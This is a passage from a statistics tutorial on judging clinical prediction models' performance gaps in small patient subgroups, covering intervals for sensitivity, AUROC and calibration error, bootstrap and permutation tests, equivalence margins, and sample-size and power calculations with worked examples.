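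The prior affects the interval more in smaller groups. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data. In the group of 2, these priors lowered the upper limit from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7 points, depending on the version, so an interval for two people mostly reflects the choice of prior. In the group of 210, the limits moved by about a point.

Ferrara and colleagues describe the Bayesian intervals as well calibrated but don't simulate their coverage, and a comparison of single intervals can't show how often any method is wrong. For sensitivity with 12 events, the exact coverage of the flat-prior interval is 98.1%, 97.4%, 88.2% and 88.6% at true values of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. That is far better than the percentile bootstrap, though not uniformly 95%. Their full audit also provides some evidence. It used the Bayesian test when any of the four cells held fewer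 people than a cut-off, and the large-sample test otherwise. Counted over all groups and 20 random splits of the census data, it found 1,097 violations with the cut-off at 30 and 1,159 with the cut-off at 1. The difference comes from groups whose smallest cell held between 1 and 29 people, and Ferrara and colleagues suspect that the large-sample test finds violations too readily in such groups.

This is consistent with the imaging study, in which André and colleagues judged the percentile interval the most robust method overall. Their smallest test set had 10 images, and their summary covers typical cases, in which the model gets some images right and some wrong. The percentile interval fails when one of those counts is close to zero. It is fairly safe to use for a group of 12 with 6 flagged events, but not for a group of 50 with no missed events. An evaluator should check the smaller of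 the two counts, flagged or missed, before trusting the interval.

### AUROC on a logit scale

AUROC isn't a simple proportion, so Wilson and Clopper-Pearson don't apply to it directly. The usual formula comes from DeLong and colleagues, who published it in 1988. For each patient $i$ with the event, let $V_i$ be the share of patients without the event who have a lower predicted risk. For each patient $j$ without the event, let $W_j$ be the share of patients with the event who have a higher predicted risk. (Ties count as half.) Both sets of values average to the AUROC, and their sample variances $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ give

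$$\widehat{\text{SE}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_V^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_W^2}{n_0}}.$$

Unlike Hanley and McNeil's formula, this assumes nothing about the shape of the predicted risks.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly when the AUROC, $A$, is near 1, because the estimate has little room above it. Computing the interval for the logit, $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, and converting the limits back fixes this. The standard error on the logit scale is $\widehat{\text{SE}}/[A(1-A)]$. In the invented subgroup, an AUROC of 0.95 with a standard error of about 0.044 would give a plain interval of 0.86 to 1.04, which includes impossible values, and a logit interval of 0.75 to 0.99. The plain interval's lower limit is 11 points higher, which would make a reader much too confident.

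*A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) compared plain and logit intervals for the AUROC in 10,000 simulated studies per setting, using a variance estimate closely related to DeLong's. With 20 patients in each outcome group and a true AUROC of 0.9, the plain interval had 89% coverage. The logit interval had 95% to 96% coverage in small samples. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) combined DeLong's variance with the logit scale and found coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 patients in total.

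Clinical subgroups usually have far more patients without the event than with it. Kottas and colleagues also tested this imbalance, with nine patients without the event for each one with it, so their smallest studies had as few as 4 events. The logit interval's coverage fell only slightly below 95%. Coverage fell to 76% for the simple formula they had proposed, which uses only the AUROC and the total number of patients. That formula is unsafe for a subgroup with rare events, even when a paper reports little else.

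Software often gives the plain interval, without a logit step. pROC uses DeLong's variance by default and, according to R Documentation, takes its limits directly from the normal distribution. Kottas and colleagues report that the ROC statement in the statistics package SAS also gives the plain interval. An evaluator can do the logit conversion by hand from the standard error.

When every patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than every patient without it, the AUROC is 1. The logit interval is then undefined because the logit of 1 is infinite, and the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1. DeLong's standard error is undefined when there is only one event, because a single value has no sample variance. In both cases, the number of events is more informative than any interval the software might report.

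### Calibration error in a small group

Binned calibration error, often called expected calibration error or ECE, fails for a different reason. The evaluator sorts patients into bins by predicted risk. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ of the $n$ patients, they compare the average predicted risk $e_b$ with the share of patients $o_b$ who had the event:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|o_b-e_b\right|.$$

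A perfectly calibrated model has a true value of zero. But the absolute value turns noise in either direction into a positive number, so errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. For a bin with true risk $r$, the average absolute difference due to noise alone is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n_b}}.$$

Suppose the invented subgroup's 150 patients fall into 10 bins of 15, and all have a true and predicted risk close to 8%. The expected ECE is then 5.6 percentage points, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Among the other 4,850 patients, with 485 in each bin, it is 1.0 point. A table would show a calibration error more than five times as large in the subgroup as in the rest, entirely because the subgroup is smaller.

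The bootstrap makes this worse. The test set's observed shares already differ from the true risks, and each resample adds about as much noise again. This roughly doubles the variance in each bin, so the replicates average about $\sqrt2\times5.6$, or 7.9 points. For a perfectly calibrated model the true value is zero, but no replicate is ever zero, because the observed share in a bin of 15 patients can be 0%, 6.7% or 13.3%, but never 8%. The percentile interval therefore has zero coverage.

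The basic interval reflects the replicates around the original estimate, which moves it in the right direction but removes only part of the bias in the calibration error. In the example, the centre moves from 7.9 to 3.3 points. André and colleagues found one metric, a version of average precision, for which the basic interval performed better than the percentile interval, and they suggest that a known upward bias in that metric may be the reason.

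A better approach is to estimate the ECE that noise alone would produce. The evaluator draws an artificial outcome for each patient, using the predicted risk as its probability, then computes the subgroup's ECE and repeats this a few thousand times. If the measured ECE is typical of these values, it gives no evidence of poor calibration. Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors within a bin.

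The observed/expected ratio avoids the problem because it doesn't use absolute values, so positive and negative errors can cancel. If the predicted risks of the 150 patients add up to 12 and 12 events occur, the ratio is 1. An exact interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, runs from 0.52 to 1.75. If no events occur, every bootstrap replicate is zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0, while the Poisson interval runs from 0 to 0.31.

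## When is a gap between two subgroups more than sampling noise?

In the invented test set, the model flagged 75% of the events in the subgroup and 79.9% of the events among everyone else, a gap of −4.9 percentage points. Both sensitivities are noisy, so the gap is too, and an evaluator needs a confidence interval for the gap itself to judge it.

### An interval for the gap

The bootstrap handles this with one extra subtraction:

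1. Draw a resample from the subgroup and compute its sensitivity.
2. Draw a separate resample from the other patients and compute their sensitivity.
3. Subtract the other patients' sensitivity from the subgroup's.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

In the invented test set, this gives an interval from −31 to +18 points. A formula gives nearly the same answer. The variances of the two estimates add, so the standard error of the gap is

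$$\sqrt{12.5^2+2.0^2}=12.7\text{ points}.$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors each way runs from about −30 to +20 percentage points. The model might therefore miss 30 more of every 100 events in the subgroup than in the larger group, or 20 fewer. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the subgroup having only 12 events. If we knew the larger group's sensitivity exactly, the standard error would fall only from 12.7 to 12.5.

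*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses this procedure for AUROC, computing the difference in each of 10,000 resamples.

The bootstrapped interval for a gap is also too narrow when the model has a perfect score in one group. If the model had flagged all 12 of the subgroup's events, the interval would be +16 to +24 points, and an evaluator would conclude that the model clearly works better in the subgroup. Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals, would give −4 to +24 instead. For the actual result of 9 of 12, Newcombe's method gives −33 to +12.

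### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The 95% interval for the gap between two groups can exclude zero even when the groups' separate 95% intervals overlap, so the many readers who conclude from overlap alone that there is no real gap can be wrong. If the two estimates have standard errors $a$ and $b$, the separate intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds $1.96(a+b)$. The interval for the gap excludes zero once the gap exceeds $1.96\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is always smaller.

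This range is widest when the standard errors are equal. The separate intervals then just touch at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, where the P value is about 0.006, but a gap of 2.77 is enough for P = 0.05. (The P value is the chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero and the method's other assumptions held.) Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, notes that many people, especially in medicine, have believed that touching intervals mean P = 0.05. At P = 0.05, the intervals overlap by a little more than half the distance from an estimate to the end of its interval.

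Greenland and colleagues give an example in which two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, overlap even though the P value for the difference is 0.03. The two estimates in this example have unequal standard errors. They also note that, when the estimates are independent and roughly normal, P is below 0.05 if the 95% intervals don't overlap and above 0.05 if either interval contains the other group's point estimate.

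The second rule helps with *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), which compares AUROC between groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The intervals overlap in 20 of 21 pairs, and the paper rightly warns that this is only descriptive. Some of those 20 gaps could be statistically significant despite the overlap. But the interval for Hispanic and Latino patients, who had the lowest AUROC, is 0.149 wide and contains the estimate for every other ethnic group, so none of the gaps between them and those groups would be significant.

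Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is most misleading for groups of similar size, such as men and women, and much less so for a tiny subgroup compared with everyone else. In the invented test set, the separate intervals for the tiny subgroup and everyone else would just touch at a gap of 28.5 points, which would have a P value of 0.02. The interval for the gap itself would exclude zero once the gap reached 24.8 points.

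Some researchers draw 84% intervals instead, so that readers can judge significance by eye. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that overlap of 84% intervals best matched a test at the 0.05 level in nearly all scenarios. But this method depends on the subgroups having similar standard errors. In the invented test set, 84% intervals would stop overlapping at a P value of about 0.11, so readers would judge too many gaps significant. Publishing the interval for the gap itself is simpler.

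### Simulating a world without a gap

A test estimates how often noise alone would produce a gap as large as the measured one. The replicates from the four steps above don't show this directly, because they centre on the measured gap of −4.9 points. Resampling takes the observed results as the truth, so it simulates a model that really does flag 75% of events in one group and 79.9% in the other.

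The subgroup has the higher sensitivity in 38% of these replicates. Evaluators often report this share as a one-sided P value, which is a reasonable shortcut if the replicates are symmetric, because moving from −4.9 to above zero is then as likely as moving from zero to below −4.9. If the replicates are skewed, the two probabilities differ. Here the second is 34%, and the difference has no practical effect, but such a difference can matter when a result is close to 5%.

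In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) simulate the absence of a gap. They resample patients with all of their images, then subtract each group's value in the full test set from its value in each replicate. Every group then varies around zero with its own amount of noise. The P value is the share of gaps between these recentred values that are at least as large as the measured gap. (They add 1 to both the count and the number of resamples so that the P value is never zero.) In the invented test set, 73% of the recentred gaps are at least 4.9 points in either direction.

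A permutation test shuffles the group labels to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance. In the invented test set, the model flagged 319 of the 400 patients with the event. The evaluator picks 12 of the 400 at random, treats them as the subgroup, computes the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. About 71% of the shuffles give a gap of at least 4.9 points. If the model had flagged all 12 events in the real subgroup, the permutation P value would be 0.13. The recentred bootstrap would give a P value near zero, because the subgroup's sensitivity would be 100% in every replicate.

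*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, that the two groups' data have the same distribution, from a weak one, that the metric has the same value in both groups. Evaluators usually want to test the weak one, but an ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, is exact for the strong one. It can give far too many false alarms when only the weak one is true.

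A permutation test can find a difference between two groups too often when their event rates differ. In one simulation, each group had 200 people, and the model correctly flagged 90% of events in both. The event rate was 80% in group A and 20% in group B. Over 10,000 runs, a permutation test at the 0.05 level found a difference in the miss rate 12.2% of the time. The real groups have about 160 and 40 events, so the gap has a standard error of 5.3 points. Shuffling the group labels leaves about 100 events in each group, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. The test therefore underestimates the sampling noise in the gap.

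Dividing each gap by its own estimated standard error (studentizing) corrects for this. With that change, the false-alarm rate was 4.9%, compared with 10.8% for the basic bootstrap, so DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the studentized permutation test. Group B had only about four missed events on average, and the bootstrap does poorly with such small counts.

Shuffling only the patients with the event, as in the invented test set, also avoids the problem for sensitivity. The number of events in each group stays fixed, and each patient is either flagged or missed, so equal sensitivity means equal distributions. This isn't enough for AUROC, because two groups can have the same AUROC but quite different distributions of predicted risk.

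| Method | What it simulates | Result in the invented test set |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap interval for the gap | the observed gap | −31 to +18 points |
| Recentred bootstrap test | equal sensitivity, with each group's own noise | P = 0.73 |
| Permutation test among events | interchangeable patients | P = 0.71 |
| Studentized permutation test among events | interchangeable patients, with each gap scaled by its standard error | P = 0.71 |

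*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) also shuffles group membership, but compares the model's loss, a score for how far each prediction is from the outcome. Debelak argues that if the model performs equally well in every group, the group labels are uninformative about the loss and the test is valid. This requires the loss to have the same distribution in every group, not just the same average. For example, two groups with different event rates will usually have different losses even if the model's predicted risks are correct in both.

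An evaluator with a small subgroup should probably report an interval for the gap first and use a test as a check. The test gives only a P value, while the interval also shows how large the gap could be.

### Two groups or two models

Most methods for comparing performance were developed for two models tested on the same patients. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis, warn that this differs crucially from comparing two groups with one model. Two models' estimates are correlated because they share patients. With $\rho$ for that correlation, the standard error of the difference is

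$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2-2\rho ab}.$$

Two separate groups of patients have $\rho=0$.

Suppose a revised model flags 330 of the 388 events in the larger group, up from 310, which raises sensitivity by 5.2 points. It catches 24 patients the old model missed and misses 4 the old model caught. If the evaluator resamples patients and runs both models on each resample, the interval for the gain is about 2.5 to 7.8 points. If they wrongly draw separate resamples for each model, the interval widens to about −0.2 to 10.5 points. Because that interval includes zero, a clear improvement could be mistaken for noise.

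*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of models for detecting skin cancer, correctly uses DeLong's test for correlated AUROCs to compare models and the version for uncorrelated AUROCs to compare women with men.

A hospital may also want to know whether a new model has a smaller gap than the old one. To find out, the evaluator resamples each group separately, evaluates both models on the same resampled patients, and computes a confidence interval for the change in the gap.

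### A significant gap in precision-recall area

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital. They examined whether differences in its performance between groups could be due to chance, and concluded that it works significantly better for White patients than for Black patients.

Their metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average positive predictive value (precision) as the threshold falls and sensitivity (recall) rises from 0 to 100%. They drew 1,000 resamples, subtracted one group's AUPRC from the other's in each, and used the share of differences at or below zero as a one-sided P value.

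| Group in the test set | Patients | Deaths | AUPRC | 95% interval | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,229 | 253 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Black | 270 | 24 | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.63 | 0.86 |

The separate intervals overlap, which doesn't by itself settle whether the gap is noise. But the interval for Black patients also contains the estimate for White patients, so a two-sided test would probably not reach significance at the 0.05 level. The published intervals imply that the gap of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.38. The finding seems to depend on the test being one-sided. A one-sided test is legitimate if the evaluator chose the direction in advance. If they chose it after seeing which group did worse, a test at the 0.05 level gives false alarms 10% of the time. Roller and colleagues don't explain how they chose the direction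 for each pair.

The metric causes a second problem. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare. With $\pi$ for the event rate, $t$ for the predicted risk of a random patient with the event, and $P(s>t)$ for the share of all patients with a higher predicted risk,

$$\text{AUROC}=1-E\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right],$$

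$$\text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s>t)}\right].$$

AUPRC depends on the event rate, both directly and through $P(s>t)$, but AUROC does not. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5 in any group, but its AUPRC equals the group's event rate. Sutariya and Petersen therefore consider precision-recall curves unsuitable for comparing groups with different event rates.

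In the test set of Roller and colleagues, 11.4% of White patients and 8.9% of Black patients died. Suppose the model ranked patients equally well in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.89 and predicted risks that, on some scale, follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who died and one for those who survived. Its AUPRC would then be about 0.60 for White patients and 0.55 for Black patients. The difference in death rates could therefore explain about 0.05 of the 0.17 gap in AUPRC, and the remaining 0.12 is only a little more than one standard error.

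The AUROC gap of 0.03 is well within the noise, since its standard error is about 0.05 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. With 24 deaths, a large disadvantage for Black patients is still possible, and Roller and colleagues are right to want the results published by group. But their test doesn't distinguish a difference in the model's performance from noise or from a difference in death rates.

### A subgroup compared with a cohort that contains it

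Ramsis and colleagues, who developed the model for narrowed leg arteries, compared each subgroup's AUROC with that of the whole cohort, using 1,000 resamples per subgroup. They found no P value below 0.05 and describe the model as "performing similarly across demographics and comorbidities".

The whole cohort includes the subgroup, which shrinks the gap. If a subgroup makes up a share $w$ of the patients and the metric is an average over patients, then

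$$\text{subgroup}-\text{whole}=(1-w)\,(\text{subgroup}-\text{rest}).$$

Men made up 55% of the patients, so a 10-point gap between men and women would appear as a 4.5-point gap between men and the whole cohort. AUROC isn't a simple average, but its gap would be diluted too.

Dilution alone would do no harm to a test that allowed for it, since the noise shrinks by the same factor. The shared patients have to enter both sides of each replicate, though. The published description suggests that Ramsis and colleagues instead compared a distribution from the subgroup with a separate one from the whole cohort. For an average over patients, treating these as independent overstates the standard error of the gap by a factor of

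$$\sqrt{\frac{1+w}{1-w}}.$$

This factor is 1.9 for men, so a real difference between men and women would have to be almost twice as large as necessary before the test detected it. The factor is nearly 3 for non-Hispanic patients, who were 79% of the cohort, but only 1.05 for Black patients, who were 5%. The design therefore increases the gap needed for detection most in the largest groups, which are the ones with enough data to reveal a modest gap.

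For Black patients the main obstacle is their number, only 126. Counting each person once, an AUROC near 0.85 would have a 95% interval of about 0.07 on either side. The absence of a significant difference is compatible with the model working noticeably worse for them. (The resampling of individual signals pushes in the other direction and makes the intervals too narrow.)

Comparing each subgroup with the remaining patients avoids overlap between the two groups, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* does this with tests for independent samples. Evaluators still have to check who is in the comparison group. Sutariya and Petersen compare a subgroup with people who differ on every attribute that defines it, so they compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out older women and younger men, and any gap combines the effects of age and sex.

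### Three verdicts instead of two

A non-significant gap is easily mistaken for evidence of equality. In the invented test set, the formula gives a P value of 0.70 both for a true gap of zero and for a true gap of −9.8 points, because the two are equally far from the measured −4.9. The data therefore support a shortfall of 9.8 points as well as they support equality, and confirm neither. Greenland and colleagues also use P = 0.70 as their example of a result that authors misread as evidence of no effect.

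Lotfinia and colleagues deal with this by publishing a critical value next to each test, roughly the smallest gap that would have been significant before correction for the number of tests. In 117 chest X-ray models at one hospital, they found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. The median critical value was 0.082, so the test could miss a gap of several hundredths in a typical model. The median rose to 0.143 when they compared only patients of similar age with the same type of X-ray view. Their finding that false positive rates differ between groups is well supported, but the evidence that the models rank patients equally well is weaker.

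To conclude that a gap is small, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as small. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, did this for two models rather than two groups. They converted complex models of death after a heart transplant into simple scoring charts, and required each chart to keep at least 90% of the original model's AUROC above 0.5. The criterion, set in advance, was that the 95% interval for

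$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{chart}}-0.9\times\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}}-0.05$$

had to lie entirely above zero. They also compared the charts with other simple models without setting a margin, and noted that those comparisons could detect a difference but could not establish equivalence.

Suppose clinicians decide before the test that a gap of 5 percentage points in sensitivity would matter, meaning 5 more missed patients for every 100 with the event. The evaluator then compares the whole confidence interval for the gap with the range from −5 to +5 points.

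| 95% interval for the gap | Excludes zero? | Verdict with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| −16 to −7 | yes | a gap that matters |
| −4 to −1 | yes | no gap that matters |
| −3 to +2 | no | no gap that matters |
| −9 to −2 | yes | undecided |
| −30 to +20 | no | undecided |

Statistical significance and the verdict can disagree in both directions. A gap of −4 to −1 is significant but too small to matter by this standard, while −9 to −2 is significant and could still be harmless or serious. (Formal equivalence tests at the 0.05 level usually use a 90% interval, which makes the "no gap that matters" verdict slightly easier to reach.)

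Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the interval, because afterwards they can nearly always find one that gives the answer they prefer. The margin should also depend on how much harm a missed case causes. Five extra missed cases per 100 may be tolerable for a model that suggests a follow-up call but unacceptable for one that detects sepsis. Setting a margin for AUROC is harder because a difference of 0.05 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of missed cases.

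The result for a small subgroup will usually be "undecided". To fit between −5 and +5, an interval must be less than 10 points wide, which takes hundreds of events in the subgroup. If the model had flagged 10 of the invented subgroup's 12 events instead of 9, the measured gap would have been 3 points in the subgroup's favour, but the interval would still have run from about −18 to +25.

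## How many patients are needed to detect a gap?

An evaluator could have known before running the model that the 12 events in the invented test set would probably be too few to show whether there was a gap. They could have checked by calculating power, the probability that a significance test detects a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power in a test at the 5% level.

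Suppose the model's sensitivity is 80% among the other patients. A permutation test among the events would find a significantly lower sensitivity in the subgroup only if the model flagged 6 or fewer of its 12 events. If the subgroup's true sensitivity is 70%, the test would detect this 10-point gap in only 12% of test sets. Power rises to 33% at a true sensitivity of 60% and 61% at 50%, and reaches 80% only when the true sensitivity is as low as 42%.

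Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance. Six out of 12 is 50%, so a significant shortfall in this subgroup always measures about 30 points or more, even when the true shortfall is 10 points.

### A formula for the number of patients

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the total number of patients needed to compare a metric between two groups:

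$$n=\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\left(\dfrac{\sigma_1^2}{p_1}+\dfrac{\sigma_2^2}{1-p_1}\right)}{\left(\tau-U_{\text{tol}}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1-\beta$ is the power. For a significance level of 5% and power of 80%, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. The measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold for 80% of test sets to give a significant result. The true gap must therefore be 2.80 standard errors, which makes the squared term 7.85.

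The share of patients drawn from group 1 is $p_1$. The gap that the evaluator wants to be able to detect is $\tau$, and $U_{\text{tol}}$ is the gap they would tolerate, which can be zero. The variance that one patient contributes in group $g$ is $\sigma_g^2$. For a sensitivity of $S_g$ in a group with event rate $\pi_g$, it is

$$\sigma_g^2=\frac{S_g(1-S_g)}{\pi_g}.$$

Dividing by the event rate converts events into patients, since at an 8% event rate it takes 12.5 patients to get one event.

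To detect a sensitivity of 70% in one group against 80% in another, with equal numbers of events, each group needs

$$\frac{7.85\times(0.7\times0.3+0.8\times0.2)}{0.10^2}\approx291\text{ events},$$

or about 3,600 patients at an 8% event rate. A 20-point gap takes only 79 events per group, but a 5-point gap takes about 1,090, or 13,600 patients. Tolerance is expensive too. If the evaluator wants to show that a true 10-point gap exceeds 5 points, the denominator shrinks to $0.05^2$ and the requirement quadruples to about 1,160 events per group.

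(Singh and colleagues state a one-sided hypothesis but use the two-sided value of 1.96. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, 229 events would be enough for the first example.)

The required number of patients depends most on $\tau$. It seems much safer to set $\tau$ to the smallest gap that would matter to patients than to take it from a small pilot study or an earlier audit, where a single prediction can change the estimate substantially. In the invented test set, using the measured gap of 4.9 points gives about 1,140 events per group. If the model had flagged 8 of the 12 events instead of 9, the same calculation would give about 170.

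Two rows in Singh and colleagues' table of variances also look misprinted. Positive predictive value is a proportion of flagged patients, so its variance per patient should be

$$\frac{\text{PPV}(1-\text{PPV})}{\text{share of patients flagged}}.$$

This agrees with the standard error that Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) give in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*. The printed row uses sensitivity in the numerator instead of positive predictive value. For a model like ADNEX, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a positive predictive value of 71.6%, the numerator becomes 0.044 instead of 0.203, and an auditor would recruit less than a quarter of the patients required. The row for negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have the event) has the same kind of error. With ADNEX's figures, an auditor using that row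 would recruit nearly four times too many patients.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that predicts high income from US census data. Its sensitivity was 79% for White people and 68% for Black people, and detecting that 11-point gap would take 1,379 people. High incomes are common in those data. At an 8% event rate, detecting the same gap would take about 6,200 people, so sample sizes from other fields can be misleadingly small.

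### The smallest gap a test set can detect

An evaluator whose data already exist can run the calculation backwards. The smallest detectable gap is the one that a test would find with a chosen power, usually 80%, and it is 2.80 times the standard error of the gap. With 12 and 388 events, and a sensitivity of 80% in both groups, that is

$$2.80\times\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{12}+\frac{0.16}{388}}\approx33\text{ points}.$$

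Even 33 points is optimistic, because a gap that large means a sensitivity of 47% in the subgroup, and estimates are noisier at 47% than at 80%. With the subgroup's own variance, the smallest detectable gap is 40 points, close to the 38 points from the exact calculation above.

| Events in the subgroup | Patients at an 8% event rate | Detectable shortfall, 388 events in comparison group | Detectable shortfall, unlimited comparison group |
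|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 150 | 40.0 points | 39.7 points |
| 50 | 625 | 20.2 points | 19.4 points |
| 100 | 1,250 | 14.5 points | 13.2 points |
| 300 | 3,750 | 9.3 points | 7.2 points |
| 1,000 | 12,500 | 6.9 points | 3.8 points |

A published "no significant difference" is hard to interpret without knowing the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. *P-WIN deployment* reports that a model for predicting critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The model detected 83% of deteriorations in White patients (95% interval 72% to 93%) and 57% in Black patients (33% to 81%), with a P value of 0.07. These intervals imply a standard error of about 13 points for the gap, so the smallest detectable gap was roughly 37 points. The test had only about a one in five chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points. It is therefore a mistake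 to call the model fair based on this test, and the measured gap of 26 points is a reason to collect more data.

The opposite mistake is to treat a list of significant gaps as a list of the largest ones. *KAISEN* compared 15 patient attributes across 16 simulated diseases. The number of diseases in which an attribute's gap reached significance had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable for that attribute raised the correlation to 0.78. The data are synthetic, but in any dataset a small gap between large groups can reach significance while a larger gap involving a small group does not.

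### Which group to enlarge

For a fixed total, the formula gives the smallest standard error when

$$p_1=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}.$$

This method, called Neyman allocation, samples each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its metric. With sensitivities of 70% and 80% and equal event rates, 53% of patients should come from the first group. An even split is nearly as good, requiring 581 events in total instead of 578. Unequal event rates matter more. If the event rate is 4% in the first group and 16% in the second, 70% of patients should come from the first, which reduces the total from about 9,800 patients with an even split to 8,500.

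If the subgroup is 3% of patients and the event rate is 8% in both groups, detecting a gap between 70% and 80% takes about 70,000 patients drawn at random from the population, but only about 7,200 with the best split between the groups. Oversampling the subgroup doesn't distort each group's own metrics as long as the patients are a random sample within each group, but metrics for the whole population then have to be weighted by the groups' true shares.

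Often there are no more subgroup patients to recruit, and the evaluator can only add to the comparison group. This soon stops helping. If both groups have the same sensitivity and the comparison group has $r$ times as many events, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{1+\frac1r}$$

times the subgroup's own standard error. With equal numbers, the gap's standard error is 41% larger than the subgroup's. With four times as many events in the comparison group it is only 12% larger, which leaves little more to gain.

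### Groups too small for any result to be significant

Below a certain group size, even the most extreme result isn't statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated these limits for the share of a group that receives an unfavourable ("negative") prediction. If 90% of the population is predicted negative, the smallest group in which a disadvantage can be significant has 35 people, all of whom must be predicted negative. In a random sample of 35 people from that population, everyone would be predicted negative about 2.5% of the time ($0.9^{35}\approx0.025$), and a two-sided test at the 5% level allows 2.5% on each side. The limit is lower when negative predictions are less common. If half the population is predicted negative, a group of 10 can show a significant disadvantage, but only if at least 9 are predicted negative.

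The same reasoning works for sensitivity, with events in place of people. If sensitivity elsewhere is 80%, missing three events out of three is enough to show that the model does worse in the subgroup, because this would happen by chance only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the time. To show that it does better, the model would have to flag at least 17 events without missing any. A subgroup with 12 events is therefore too small to show a significant advantage, even if the model flags all 12.

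These limits identify groups that are too small to test, but a group above the limit may still be too small to detect a gap reliably. With three events and a true sensitivity of 50%, the model would miss all three events in only one test set in eight. An evaluator who tests every group above the limit will still fail to detect most of the real gaps in the smallest of those groups.

### Planning to show that a gap is small

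Showing that a model works equally well for two groups usually takes more data than finding a large gap between them. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points, an equivalence test needs about 1,100 events per group for 80% power.

*Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser standard, which requires the ratio of the two groups' sensitivities to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. With a sensitivity of 75% and an event rate of 25%, the test needs about 900 patients if the groups are equal in size and 2,600 if the disadvantaged group is a tenth of the total. If the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the total, the test needs 1,200 patients, or 30,700 if the event rate is 1% instead of 25%.

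When the allowed gap is set as a ratio, the number of patients needed depends on whether the evaluator compares sensitivities or miss rates, although the two contain the same information. The requirement of 1,200 patients for sensitivities becomes 11,100 for miss rates. Four-fifths of a 75% sensitivity is 60%, which allows a 15-point shortfall, whereas a ratio of 1.25 allows a 25% miss rate to rise by only about 6 points. A margin in percentage points gives the same requirement for both measures.

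Watson and colleagues also apply their method to published cancer models. One study of a model that detects a lung cancer mutation had 1,465 patients, but only 6.1% (about 89) were of Asian ancestry, and perhaps 22 of those had the mutation. The study had high power to show equal specificity (the share of patients without the mutation whom the model doesn't flag) between Asian and European patients, but low power to show equal sensitivity.

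### Planning for a narrow interval instead

A power calculation requires the evaluator to assume a size for the gap, often without a good way to choose one. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, base the sample size on precision instead. The evaluator sets a maximum width for each metric's 95% interval, calculates the sample size each metric requires, and uses the largest. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, defend this approach by arguing that validation studies mostly aim to estimate performance rather than test a hypothesis.

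For sensitivity and the other proportions, Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of 10 points or less. For sensitivity, the number of patients is

$$N=\frac{S(1-S)}{\pi\,(\text{width}/3.92)^2}.$$

With the invented test set's event rate of 8%, a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.80, a subgroup would need the following numbers for an interval 0.10 wide.

| Metric | Patients in the subgroup |
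|---|---|
| False positive rate | 270 |
| AUROC | 1,020 |
| Positive predictive value | 1,190 |
| Sensitivity | 3,070 |

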